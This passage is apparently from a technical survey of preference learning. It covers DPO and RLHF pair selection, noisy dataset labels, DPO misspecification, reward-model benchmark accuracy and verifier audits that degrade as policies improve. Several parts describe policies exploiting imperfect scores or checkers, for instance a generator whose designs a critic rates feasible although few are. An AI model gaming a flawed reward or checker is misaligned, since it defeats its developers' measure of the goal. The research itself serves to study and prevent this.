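Developers can also use margins to decide which pairs to train on. A common rule is to sample several answers per prompt and pair the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. More samples should give better chosen answers and wider margins. But when Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) increased the number of samples from 5 to 200 in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, the trained policies didn't steadily improve, and some got worse.

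They then took seven answers from each prompt's 200 samples: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings. The best results usually came from pairing an answer two standard deviations above the mean with one two standard deviations below it. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points more than pairing the best with the worst. Pairing the same chosen answer with an answer only one standard deviation below it gave 34.6%.

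Pairs of the best and worst answers had the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 answers probably has an obvious flaw, so a policy learns little by avoiding it. Mixed-model pairs cause a similar problem in safety training, though here all the answers come from the policy.

For practical use, Xiao and colleagues suggest choosing the best of all the samples and rejecting the worst of a random five. If scores follow a bell curve, the worst of five is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so two standard deviations can't be a precise requirement. With 400 samples, their method reached 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for pairing the best of all 400 with the worst. Other researchers had reported 48.2% for the usual method with five samples, so the benefit of taking hundreds more may be small.

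Some selection rules look at the policy as well as the score. One favors pairs with a wide reward margin, and another favors pairs on which the policy's implicit rewards are close together, since the policy has not yet learned to separate them. The two often disagree about the same pair. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine them into a measure called *alignment potential*:

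$$\big|r(y_c) - r(y_r)\big| - \big|\hat r(y_c) - \hat r(y_r)\big|,$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\hat r$ is the policy's implicit reward. At the ideal solution of RLHF the two margins are equal, so the difference estimates how much the policy still has to learn from a pair. DPO's implicit rewards are all zero before training, so Huang and colleagues use the average log-probability per token instead, multiplied by $\beta$. The value of $\beta$ then decides which margin counts for more, and it needs tuning.

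The absolute values guard against mistakes by the reward model. In one pair, the reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2 points, while the policy preferred the correct one by 5.5. Without absolute values, the pair would score 11.7, almost seven times the average, and look extremely valuable. With them, it scores only 0.7. However, the rule also passes over pairs where the reward model is right and the policy is confidently wrong.

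Huang and colleagues compared training on the 40% of pairs with the highest alignment potential against training on a random 40%. Selecting pairs this way raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 2.5 points for one model and 6.2 for the other. In a later test, training on 30,000 selected pairs, some with newly generated prompts, scored 2.3 points higher than training on the full set of about 60,000.

### Public datasets with doubtful labels

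All these rules assume that the better answer is usually the one chosen. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked this for five public datasets by scoring both answers in every pair with a separate reward model. In four of the datasets, including the Tülu 3 data and UltraFeedback, the chosen answer got the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. The share was higher in the fifth, a set of code comparisons, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are easy to spot.

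This doesn't mean that 20–30% of the labels are wrong. The reward model makes mistakes too, and many pairs contain nearly identical answers. In HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, most score differences were close to zero. These disagreements may also be concentrated in particular subjects or styles, unlike random label flips.

Djuhera and colleagues used their annotations to build a new dataset. They first kept pairs in which the prompt was good, the reward model also preferred the chosen answer, and that answer had a reasonably high score. A version of Llama 3.1 trained on these 170,000 pairs averaged 54.2 over 14 benchmarks, barely better than the 54.0 from the full Tülu 3 data. The filter had removed too many examples of some tasks. Adding 17,000 mathematics and code pairs and 3,000 pairs for general questions and reasoning raised the average to 56.0.

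The final dataset, UltraMix, is 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 data and gave better results on all eight models that Djuhera and colleagues tested. Most of the gain on Llama came from restoring the balance of tasks, not from removing doubtful labels. They chose the additions after seeing where the first version did poorly on the same benchmarks, so results on new tasks might be less favorable.

### Margin and connectivity

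Pukdee and colleagues show that the number of comparisons needed to learn the score behind a dataset depends on two properties of the data. One is the margin, which here means the difference between two answers' true scores under the log-ratio at the start of this section. A model orders two answers correctly as long as its error in estimating their margin is smaller than the margin itself, so wider margins leave more room for error.

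The other property is *connectivity*, which measures whether the pairs in the dataset pin down the comparisons that matter later. Suppose a dataset compares recipes with recipes and poems with poems, but never a recipe with a poem. Adding ten points to every poem's score changes none of the margins in the dataset, so the data can't show whether a given poem is better than a given recipe. To measure this in general, take any two scoring functions $f$ and $g$ that the model could learn, and let $\Delta f$ and $\Delta g$ be the margins they give to a pair. Connectivity is the smallest possible value of

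$$\lambda = \frac{\text{average of } (\Delta f - \Delta g)^2 \text{ over the pairs in the dataset}}{\text{variance of } f - g \text{ over the test answers to a prompt}}.$$

If $\lambda$ is zero, two scores can match on every training pair and still differ on new answers. In the example of the customer's parcel, one score could reward giving the status and another could reward bullet points, and both would give every training pair the same margin. Replies with only one of these features would raise the connectivity, provided they appear in pairs where the two features don't go together.

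Margin and connectivity combine into a bound on accuracy. With high probability, the share of test pairs that the learned score orders correctly is at least

$$\Pr\big(|\text{true margin}| \ge k\big) - \frac{C}{k^2\lambda}$$

for any positive $k$, where $C$ gets smaller as the number of comparisons grows. Accuracy here means agreement with the score that generated the pairs, which may have little to do with the goal.

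Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on 16 artificial items with known scores. Spacing the scores evenly, without changing their order, made them easier to learn from few comparisons. Connectivity was low when the rejected items were nearly all very bad or nearly all very good, and low connectivity went with poor accuracy. Increasing connectivity helped only when margins were already wide enough. The result for very bad rejected items fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that the worst available answer is not the best one to reject, although the two groups' experiments measured different things.

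A final test used 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets to train small reward models on top of Llama 3.1. The table shows how well these models ordered new UltraFeedback pairs that a stronger reward model had labeled.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (times 10,000) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
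| Stanford Human Preferences | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The Reddit comments in the Stanford data have the narrowest margins but gave better results than either dataset with many safety comparisons, probably because they cover more of the differences that matter in UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback did best and has the widest margins and fairly high connectivity, but it also had the advantage of matching the test data. PKU-SafeRLHF has the lowest connectivity and still slightly beat Anthropic's data, so connectivity alone doesn't explain the results. Four datasets are too few to establish how much each property contributes, and the test measured reward models, not the policies that would learn from them.

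## Failures caused by the loss or the starting policy

Even when every label is right and the pairs differ in the intended way, training can fail for reasons that a new scoring function won't fix. The loss may produce a harmful update from sound comparisons, or the policy may start so far from the preferred answers that it never learns to produce them.

### When the policy cannot express the score

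DPO is meant to reach the same policy as RLHF, but its derivation assumes that training can set each answer's probability freely. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so raising the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of others. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when this assumption fails, DPO can make a policy worse, even with unlimited data and no labeling errors.

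Their example has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the answers with probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three are equally likely. Training can make A more likely only by making B less likely, and vice versa.

The gaps between the policy's implicit rewards are $2\beta\theta$ for A over B, $\beta\theta$ for A over C and $-\beta\theta$ for B over C. The true gaps are −1, 1 and 2. To match them, $\beta\theta$ would have to be −0.5, 1 and −2 at the same time. DPO instead fits a compromise value that depends on how often the dataset compares each pair. The table shows the results for $\beta = 1$ when each answer wins as often as the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

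| Training | A (reward 2) | B (reward 3) | C (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons A with C | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| DPO, equal numbers of all three | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons A with B | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

If nearly all comparisons are between A and C, the policy correctly learns that A is better than C. But it also becomes less likely to choose B, the best answer, and the average reward falls below its starting value. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions wouldn't help.

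In general, DPO finds the implicit rewards that minimize

$$\sum_{a,b} n_{ab}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{ab}\,\|\,\hat P_{ab}\big),$$

where $n_{ab}$ is the number of comparisons between answers $a$ and $b$, $P_{ab}$ is the true probability that $a$ wins, and $\hat P_{ab}$ is the probability that the policy implies. If the policy can express the true rewards, every term can be zero and the numbers of comparisons don't matter. If it can't, they act as weights that determine where the policy makes its errors.

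RLHF avoids this problem if its reward model is accurate. The reference policy has a KL penalty of zero, so the policy that maximizes reward minus penalty can't have a lower average reward than the reference policy.

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds two trainable numbers per pair to the loss, one for each answer's implicit reward. These numbers absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't express. Without a restriction, they could absorb all of it, and the policy would learn nothing. A penalty pushes them toward values that would have no effect on the policy if RLHF used them as rewards. In the example, this means A and B must get the same extra amount. The true rewards of 2, 3 and 1 then split into −0.5, 0.5 and 0 for the policy and 2.5, 2.5 and 1 for the extra numbers. This gives $\beta\theta = -0.5$ however many comparisons there are of each kind, as long as they link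 all three answers. The average reward is then 2.20, below RLHF's 2.42, because the method is designed for a large $\beta$, which keeps the policy close to the reference policy.

Gopalan and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. When they trained on pairs made from MMLU-Pro questions, DPO reached 46.6% on held-out questions and AuxDPO reached 52.0%. AuxDPO was also clearly better when training could change only a small part of the model, as the theory predicts. But the experiments don't measure how much of the true reward the policies were unable to express, so some of the gain may have another cause.

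A larger model can express more reward functions, but some preferences fit no set of scores, as in the first section's example, where A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 73% of the time. Wills and colleagues measure this with *triangle-curl*. For any three answers, they add the log-odds that the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. This sum is always zero for Bradley–Terry preferences, but in the example it is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. Triangle-curl is the average square of the sum over random triples. If triangle-curl is positive, and both true and predicted preference probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, DPO's loss can't reach its theoretical minimum, however large the model.

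The effect on the policy can be mild. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, DPO's best fit in this example predicts 66%, 66% and 80%. These probabilities are somewhat inaccurate, but the order is right.

### When the starting policy prefers the rejected answer

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) tested whether the chat models of the time gave chosen answers a higher probability than rejected ones. On common preference datasets, most models did so for fewer than 60% of pairs. On one validation set, the figure for four models, including Llama 2 Chat, was only 40–42%. If training had minimized its loss perfectly, it would typically have been above 90%. Chosen answers are often longer, and a longer answer has a lower total probability, which explains part of the shortfall. But after adjusting for length, the models still ranked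 only 53–54% of the pairs correctly.

Most of these pairs came from test or validation sets, but the problem also appeared on training data. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO on Anthropic's comparisons. When its validation loss was lowest, the model correctly ranked fewer than 10% of the training pairs that it had ranked wrongly at the start.

They trace this to the reference policy. DPO's loss depends on how much the policy has changed since the start of training, so it can fall a long way before the chosen answer becomes the more probable one. Let $c$ be the rejected answer's log-probability under the reference policy minus the chosen answer's. The trained policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when the pair's loss is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss must fall to 0.31 if $c$ is 10,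 and to 0.009 if $c$ is 47. At a loss of 0.009, the pair's weight in the gradient is only about 2% of its starting value.

Values of $c$ this large are common. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the reference log-ratio, which is $-c$, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs based on UltraFeedback. Its standard deviation was 46.7. They wanted to know how often even the ideal RLHF policy $\pi^*$ would favor the rejected answer. The formula for that policy gives

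$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)}{\beta}.$$

If the reference policy favors the rejected answer strongly enough, the right-hand side stays negative. With $\beta = 0.1$, this happened for 45.5% of pairs. The reward term averaged only 0.20, so it rarely changed the sign, and 45.5% is in effect the share of pairs whose rejected answer was more probable under the reference policy. When answers are hundreds of tokens long, which one is more probable often has little to do with quality.

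Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if no pair in the dataset is like this. This is too strong, because they concede in their appendix that the algebra behind DPO holds with or without such pairs. If the labels follow Bradley–Terry frequencies, the two methods still have the same ideal policy, even if it favors some rejected answers. If the same answer in a pair always wins, their ideal policies differ on every pair, and on the 45.5% of pairs like this they also favor different answers.

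In another experiment, Yang and colleagues deliberately corrupted the reference policy by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. They then ran preference training on the remaining pairs with their original labels. They compared DPO with their own method, constrained preference optimization (CPO), which subtracts an extra margin from the gap inside the loss so that each pair's gradient stays large for longer. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

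| Data used to corrupt the model | Pairs where ideal RLHF favors the rejected answer | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

CPO did much better on the same pairs from the same starting policies, so much of DPO's weakness here comes from its loss. It is less clear that DPO gets worse as the reference policy gets worse. DPO's win rate didn't fall steadily as corruption increased, and more corruption also left fewer pairs for preference training. Yang and colleagues don't report a DPO run from the uncorrupted model with the same judge, so the total damage from corruption is unknown.

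It is also unclear why CPO works. A simpler fix is to treat the two answers as equally likely under the reference policy whenever that policy gives the rejected answer a higher probability. Starting from the uncorrupted model, this fix gave a win rate of 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO. It should have done about as well as CPO if the reference policy's wrong rankings were the only problem.

### Lower loss without better answers

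Ranking more training pairs correctly doesn't always make a policy better. Chen and colleagues also tracked how often GPT-4 preferred the trained Pythia model's answers to the starting model's. At first, this win rate rose with the share of correctly ranked pairs. As the policy moved further from its starting point, that share kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on test data was also still falling, so this wasn't ordinary overfitting.

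Wills and colleagues describe what a low DPO loss guarantees. They define accuracy as how often the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the other answer's is higher under the trained policy than under the reference policy. If the loss is within $\varepsilon$ of its theoretical minimum, this accuracy is within $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ of the best possible. For example, a loss within 0.01 of the minimum puts accuracy within about 14 percentage points of the best possible. But accuracy doesn't account for any answer outside the pair, and it can improve while both answers in the pair become less likely.

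*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where the loss falls even though the chosen answer becomes less likely. Suppose training lowers the probability of the chosen answer from 40% under the reference policy to 20%, and that of the rejected answer from 10% to 1%. The chosen answer is now 20 times as likely as the rejected one instead of 4 times, so with $\beta = 1$ the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.18. But the total probability of all other answers has grown from 50% to 79%, and the preference pair gives no information about their quality.

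When Cho and colleagues used DPO to train a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs, the probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers fell. Their alternative, bounded DPO, changes the loss by replacing the policy's probability of the rejected answer with a mixture of that probability and the reference policy's. With equal weights, the mixture can't fall below half the reference probability, which limits how much lowering the rejected answer's probability can reduce the loss. In the example, the mixture is 5.5%, and the loss rises from 0.69 to 0.74 instead of falling.

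They also compared the two losses on the same training pairs.

| Model and test | DPO | Bounded DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, instruction following (IFEval) | 25.3 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction following (IFEval) | 72.7 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 27.5 | 30.0 |

These differences are small, and each comes from a single run per method. Ordinary DPO also improved the smaller model's IFEval score, which was 23.0 after supervised fine-tuning. In the rocket-engine experiment, by contrast, changing only the ranking rule more than doubled the success rate. A better loss can help with a good dataset, but Cho and colleagues' results don't suggest that DPO usually fails to learn from one.

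### When a perfect score does not help

RLHF's objective is more closely tied to win rate than DPO's loss is. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue in *Preference learning made easy* that win rate is the only measure of a policy that follows from preference data without further assumptions. If the score is accurate and preferences have the Bradley–Terry form, improving RLHF's objective, apart from the KL penalty, improves a form of win rate. Lowering DPO's loss does not guarantee this, partly because DPO trains on a fixed set of answers that the current policy may rarely give. RLHF with a perfect score should therefore do very well.

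To test this, they fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on two public datasets, from OpenAssistant and Anthropic. A judge model relabeled all the preference pairs and later graded the trained policies, so its judgments defined the goal. This let them compare RLHF using a reward model fitted to the judge's labels with RLHF using the judge directly as the reward. The table shows win rates against the starting policy.

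| $\beta$ | OpenAssistant, reward model | OpenAssistant, judge | Anthropic, reward model | Anthropic, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 62.1% | 49.6% | 70.5% | 42.0% |
| 0.01 | 64.0% | 44.3% | 63.9% | 55.1% |
| 0.1 | 66.7% | 53.7% | 69.4% | 50.3% |
| 1 | 58.5% | 46.2% | 54.6% | 48.6% |

The perfect score did worse in all eight comparisons, and in five of them the policy ended up worse than it started.

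The two scores entered training differently, which may explain part of this. The reward model scored each answer on its own, while the judge compared it with a single random answer from the starting policy, which adds noise. The judge's reward was also the log-odds of winning, which becomes extreme when the judge is nearly certain. When the reward was the plain probability of winning, training with the judge gave win rates of 65–68% on Anthropic's data for the three smaller values of $\beta$.

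Zhang and Ranganath ran 72 combinations of dataset, score, $\beta$ and transformation of the preference probability. The final training loss was strongly associated with the win rate ($p < 0.0001$). They found no clear association between the win rate and the source of the score ($p = 0.97$), $\beta$ ($p = 0.13$) or the transformation ($p$ between 0.54 and 0.87). They conclude that successful optimization matters more than the choice of objective.

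Some association with training loss is expected, since the loss in these runs largely reflects how well the policy's answers score. All the scores also approximated the judge well, and the learned ones agreed with it on 80–85% of pairs. The result therefore shows that optimization can matter more than small differences between good scores. It provides little evidence about a score that rewards answers further from the goal, which would do more harm if optimized successfully.

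### Telling a bad score from a bad loss

We can narrow down the cause of a failure by measuring new answers from the trained policy in two ways, by their average training score and by a trusted measure of the goal. DPO's loss can't replace the average training score, because the loss can fall while the policy's own answers get no better by the score used to label the pairs.

| Training score | Goal | Most likely cause |
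|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | No failure, though the gains may later reverse |
| Rises | Stays flat or falls | The score |
| Stays flat or falls | Stays flat or falls | The loss, the optimization, the starting policy or the pairs |

The second row describes Plesner and colleagues' run with the small judge model, whose ratings kept rising after the true score had peaked. The third row has more possible causes. The score may still be the cause if it hardly varies among the policy's answers, or the policy may be learning an unintended difference between the answers in each pair.

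Training with another loss on the same pairs helps separate these causes. If the second loss succeeds, the pairs contained enough information and the first loss failed to use it, as with DPO and CPO on the corrupted models. The comparison is fair only if both losses get the same tuning and the policies move about equally far from the reference policy. Otherwise, a loss may look better just because it learns less from a bad score. In Ye and colleagues' experiments with an unreliable judge, cDPO lost less accuracy than DPO over four rounds, but neither fixed the judge's mistakes.

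If every loss fails, the remaining test is to replace the score with the trusted measure while keeping the loss and the starting policy the same. DPO succeeded when Ye and colleagues replaced their judge with an oracle, which suggests that the judge had caused the failure. In Zhang and Ranganath's experiment, the same kind of replacement made the results worse, which suggests that the problem was in the optimization.

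## Testing a score before and during training

Training a policy takes far more compute than scoring a few thousand answers, so developers would like to know before training whether a score will work. They usually check its ranking accuracy on a benchmark, which public leaderboards also use to order reward models. Several groups have trained policies with many reward models to find out how well this accuracy predicts the result of training.

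### Benchmark accuracy

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on copies of one dataset, each with a different share of its labels flipped. They treated each model in turn as the goal and the other nine as imperfect scores for it, then measured what fraction of the possible gain a policy achieved with each imperfect score. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation with this fraction of 0.75 when the score was used only to pick the best of several answers, and 0.61 when it was used to train a policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. More accurate reward models therefore tended to work better, but policies trained on equally accurate ones could differ widely.

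Accuracy would be enough if a score's errors were pure noise. Suppose each score is the true value plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. If the score orders a share $a$ of pairs correctly, each point gained on the score then brings, on average,

$$\sin^2\!\big(\pi(a - \tfrac12)\big)$$

points on the goal. This is 0.10 at an accuracy of 60%, 0.50 at 75% and 0.90 at 90%. Some of Wen and colleagues' results were far from this curve, probably because a trained reward model's errors favor particular kinds of answers. Two reward models can make equally many mistakes and still push a policy in different directions.

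In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones. They trained reward models for different numbers of steps to judge the relevance, factuality and completeness of long answers, then used them to train three sizes of T5, an older language model. The evidence for a paradox is weak because the reward models that graded the finished policies were right only 70–78% of the time, hardly more often than the best ones used in training, and all the results come from one dataset. On relevance and completeness, the reward model that trained the best policy also gave more varied scores than the most accurate one, so reward variance may explain part of the pattern.

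Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers that the Tülu model had written to each question from seven other benchmarks. The quality of the reward models' picks correlated at 0.87 with their scores on RewardBench 2. The researchers then trained the same Tülu model with PPO, using 17 different reward models. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks, while a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3.

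| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu, data includes the Tülu prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tülu, flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tülu, other prompts only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

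A developer who went by the benchmark would have chosen a reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct. Those reward models were the best at picking among 16 answers, but training with them raised the policy's average by at most 2.3 points. The nine reward models in the first row raised it by 5.4 to 6.6 points, and the best result came from the one with the second-lowest benchmark score. Excluding the three reward models trained on flipped labels, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is −0.72. A developer could use the benchmark to rule out very bad reward models, but not to find the best of the others. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other reward-model benchmarks.

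Picking the best of 16 answers is an easier test of a score than training on it. The KL divergence from the original policy is at most $\log 16 - 15/16$, or about 1.8, so the results stay close to what the policy already writes. PPO can move the policy much further, toward answers the reward model overrates. It is less clear why it helps to build the reward model from the same model as the policy. Malik and colleagues found that reward models give slightly higher scores to answers from the model they were built on, but did not test whether this causes the benefit. They advise developers to apply a successful reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the reward model.

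Studies from 2026 also find a weak link between accuracy and training results. In *R-Align* (2026), the accuracy of judge models on three benchmarks correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the policies they trained. The correlations were low partly because the judges were so similar, with accuracies between 73% and 76% on one benchmark, HelpSteer3. Wen and colleagues had flipped labels to create large differences, which are easier to detect. On HelpSteer3, a measure that checks the judge's reasons as well as its choice correlated at 0.947 with policy quality. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models follow individual users' preferences, had a rank correlation of 0.37 with PPO results, compared with only 0.03 and 0.14 for two older benchmarks.

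### Harm-aware accuracy

Ranking accuracy treats all wrongly ordered pairs as equally bad. But an answer gains probability only if its score is above the policy's average, so it does little harm to overrate a bad answer that still scores below average. Shang and colleagues use this fact to define *harm-aware accuracy*. For pairs, it is

$$\text{HAcc} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\in\mathcal{S}} \mathbb{1}\Big[s(x,y_r) < \max\big\{s(x,y_c),\ \bar V(x)\big\}\Big].$$

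Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of test pairs, $y_c$ is the answer that is better under the goal, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. $\bar V(x)$ is the average score of the policy's own answers to the prompt, estimated from ten samples. A pair counts as correct if the worse answer scores below the better answer or below the policy's average.

Suppose a score gives the four replies about the late parcel these points: 2 for the status, 3 for the apology, 0 for the request for the order number and 1 for "stuff happens". It orders two of the six pairs wrongly, so its ordinary accuracy is 67%. One mistake is ranking "stuff happens" above the request for the order number. Harm-aware accuracy doesn't count this as an error, because "stuff happens" scores below the reference policy's average of 1.6. The other mistake, ranking the apology above the status, still counts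 because the apology scores above that average. Harm-aware accuracy is therefore 83%.

The measure can be too lenient. If a score also puts the best answer to a prompt below the average, training makes that answer rarer, but the measure may still count the pair as correct.

Shang and colleagues trained four policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters on UltraFeedback prompts. They trained each policy three times with each of 13 reward models, and used a separate reward model as the goal. For three of the policies, the table shows how much a developer would have gained on the goal by choosing the reward model that scored highest on each kind of accuracy.

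| Policy | Largest gain with any reward model | Gain if chosen by ordinary accuracy | Gain if chosen by harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.374 | 0.278 | 0.374 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.457 | 0.376 | 0.457 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.281 | 0.236 | 0.218 |

Selecting by harm-aware accuracy gave the best reward model for both Llama policies, but for OLMo it gave a worse one than selecting by ordinary accuracy. Across the experiments, harm-aware accuracy usually predicted gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but its rank correlation with them stayed below 0.4. For OLMo, both measures had a correlation of about −0.2 with the gains. Weighting the pairs by how likely the policy was to write their answers didn't consistently help.

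A small InternLM reward model ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly for all three policies in the table, but its effects on them differed widely. It gave OLMo the largest gain of any reward model and the larger Llama policy the smallest. The smaller Llama policy collapsed, with a change of −1.945. Harm-aware accuracy was nearly the same for OLMo (85.4%) and the smaller Llama (85.0%), so it didn't predict the collapse either.

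These accuracies were measured on the prompts used in training. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a much worse predictor of the gains and correlated negatively with them. The reward model with the highest accuracy on that benchmark, 73.9%, produced OLMo's smallest gain, while the one with the lowest, 38.7%, produced the second largest.

### When a better policy makes a checker look worse

Developers also need to test scores during training, since a checker that works on old answers may fail on new ones. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* describes one such test that becomes misleading as the policy improves, a problem it calls *audit collapse*.

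Suppose an answer to a math problem succeeds only if it is both correct and boxed, but one checker tests only for the box. Developers might audit this checker by collecting fresh answers from the policy and measuring how well the checker's scores separate successes from failures. A common measure is the *AUC*, the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

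Some failures have no box, while others have a box and a wrong answer. Let $q$ be the share of failures that have a box. The AUC is then

$$\text{AUC} = (1-q)\,A_{\text{own}} + q\,A_{\text{cross}},$$

where $A_{\text{own}}$ is the AUC for successes against answers without a box, and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is the AUC for successes against boxed wrong answers. Only $A_{\text{own}}$ measures the checker's actual job.

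A perfect box checker always scores a success above an answer without a box, so $A_{\text{own}} = 1$. It gives every boxed answer the same score, so $A_{\text{cross}} = \tfrac12$. Its AUC is therefore $(1-q) + q/2 = 1 - q/2$. Once the policy has learned to box nearly all its answers, most of the remaining failures are boxed, so $q$ is high. At $q = 0.9$ the checker's AUC is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$, barely better than guessing.

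In the GSM8K experiment, $q$ rose from 0.16 to 0.96 during training, and the AUC of a learned format checker fell from 0.919 to 0.506. Its AUC against answers without a box fell only from 0.997 to 0.995.

Knowing $q$ isn't enough to correct the result. At $q = 0.9$, a checker that always scores unboxed answers above successes would also get 0.55 if its $A_{\text{cross}}$ were 0.61. The audit can also rank the worse of two checkers higher. For the rocket engines, an imperfect learned checker got 0.532 while a perfect feasibility checker got 0.515, because the learned checker's scores also contained a little information about mass.

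Retraining a checker in response to such an audit can ruin it. The researchers tried this on the heartbeat-detection task, using small neural networks or sets of decision trees as checkers to predict whether a program stayed within its technical limits. After preference training, few of the policies' programs broke these limits. The table shows the checkers' AUC for telling programs within the limits from the rest, measured on answers from before preference training.

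| Data for retraining the checker | Llama, network | Llama, trees | Phi, network | Phi, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| New answers, labeled by overall success | 0.883 | 0.567 | 0.908 | 0.519 |
| New answers, labeled by the limits | 0.999 | 0.765 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| New and old answers, labeled by the limits | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Labels for overall success did the most damage, because they taught the checker to reject programs that met the limits but failed for another reason. The retrained checkers also did worse on programs from a third model, Gemma. When they helped choose one of 16 programs, more of the chosen programs broke the limits and fewer succeeded. Correct labels mostly prevented the damage, but one checker still fell to 0.765 because the new answers contained too few violations to learn from. Adding answers from the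 original policy prevented the damage in all four cases.

A developer who retrained whenever the audit's AUC fell by 0.05 would have retrained all four checkers, although none had a fault. Testing each checker against labels for its own criterion, on data that still contain violations, is safer. If the developer labels only fresh failures, finding 50 answers without a box takes about 1,250 labels at $q = 0.96$. Keeping old failures avoids this extra labeling.

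The formula for the AUC is exact, but the evidence on retraining comes from small checkers and a single task with precise technical limits. A falling AUC can also reflect a real problem. In another engine experiment, a generator trained against the critic produced designs that the critic rated as almost certainly feasible, but only 1.8% of them were feasible.

### A sequence of tests

No published experiment has included the following tests as a sequence. They are ordered by estimated effort, since the first four need only scored and graded answers, while the last two require training runs.

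A developer can first check whether the score agrees with the goal on the current policy's answers. This involves sampling several answers to each of a few hundred training prompts, grading them with the trusted measure, and computing the covariance between score and grade for each prompt. If the average covariance is near or below zero, training on the score is unlikely to help. The covariance rule justifies this test for small changes to the policy, and experiments support using the training prompts. Besides Shang and colleagues' result with RewardBench 2, Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted PPO results less well as they reworded or replaced more of the test prompts.

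The experimental case for on-policy answers is weaker. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on the policy's own answers had a rank correlation of 0.65 with PPO results, compared with 0.61 for accuracy on the benchmark's answers. When the task was picking the best of several answers, the correlation was lower for the policy's own answers (0.64) than for the benchmark's (0.75). Grading five answers per prompt instead of two raised the PPO correlation only from 0.64 to 0.67.

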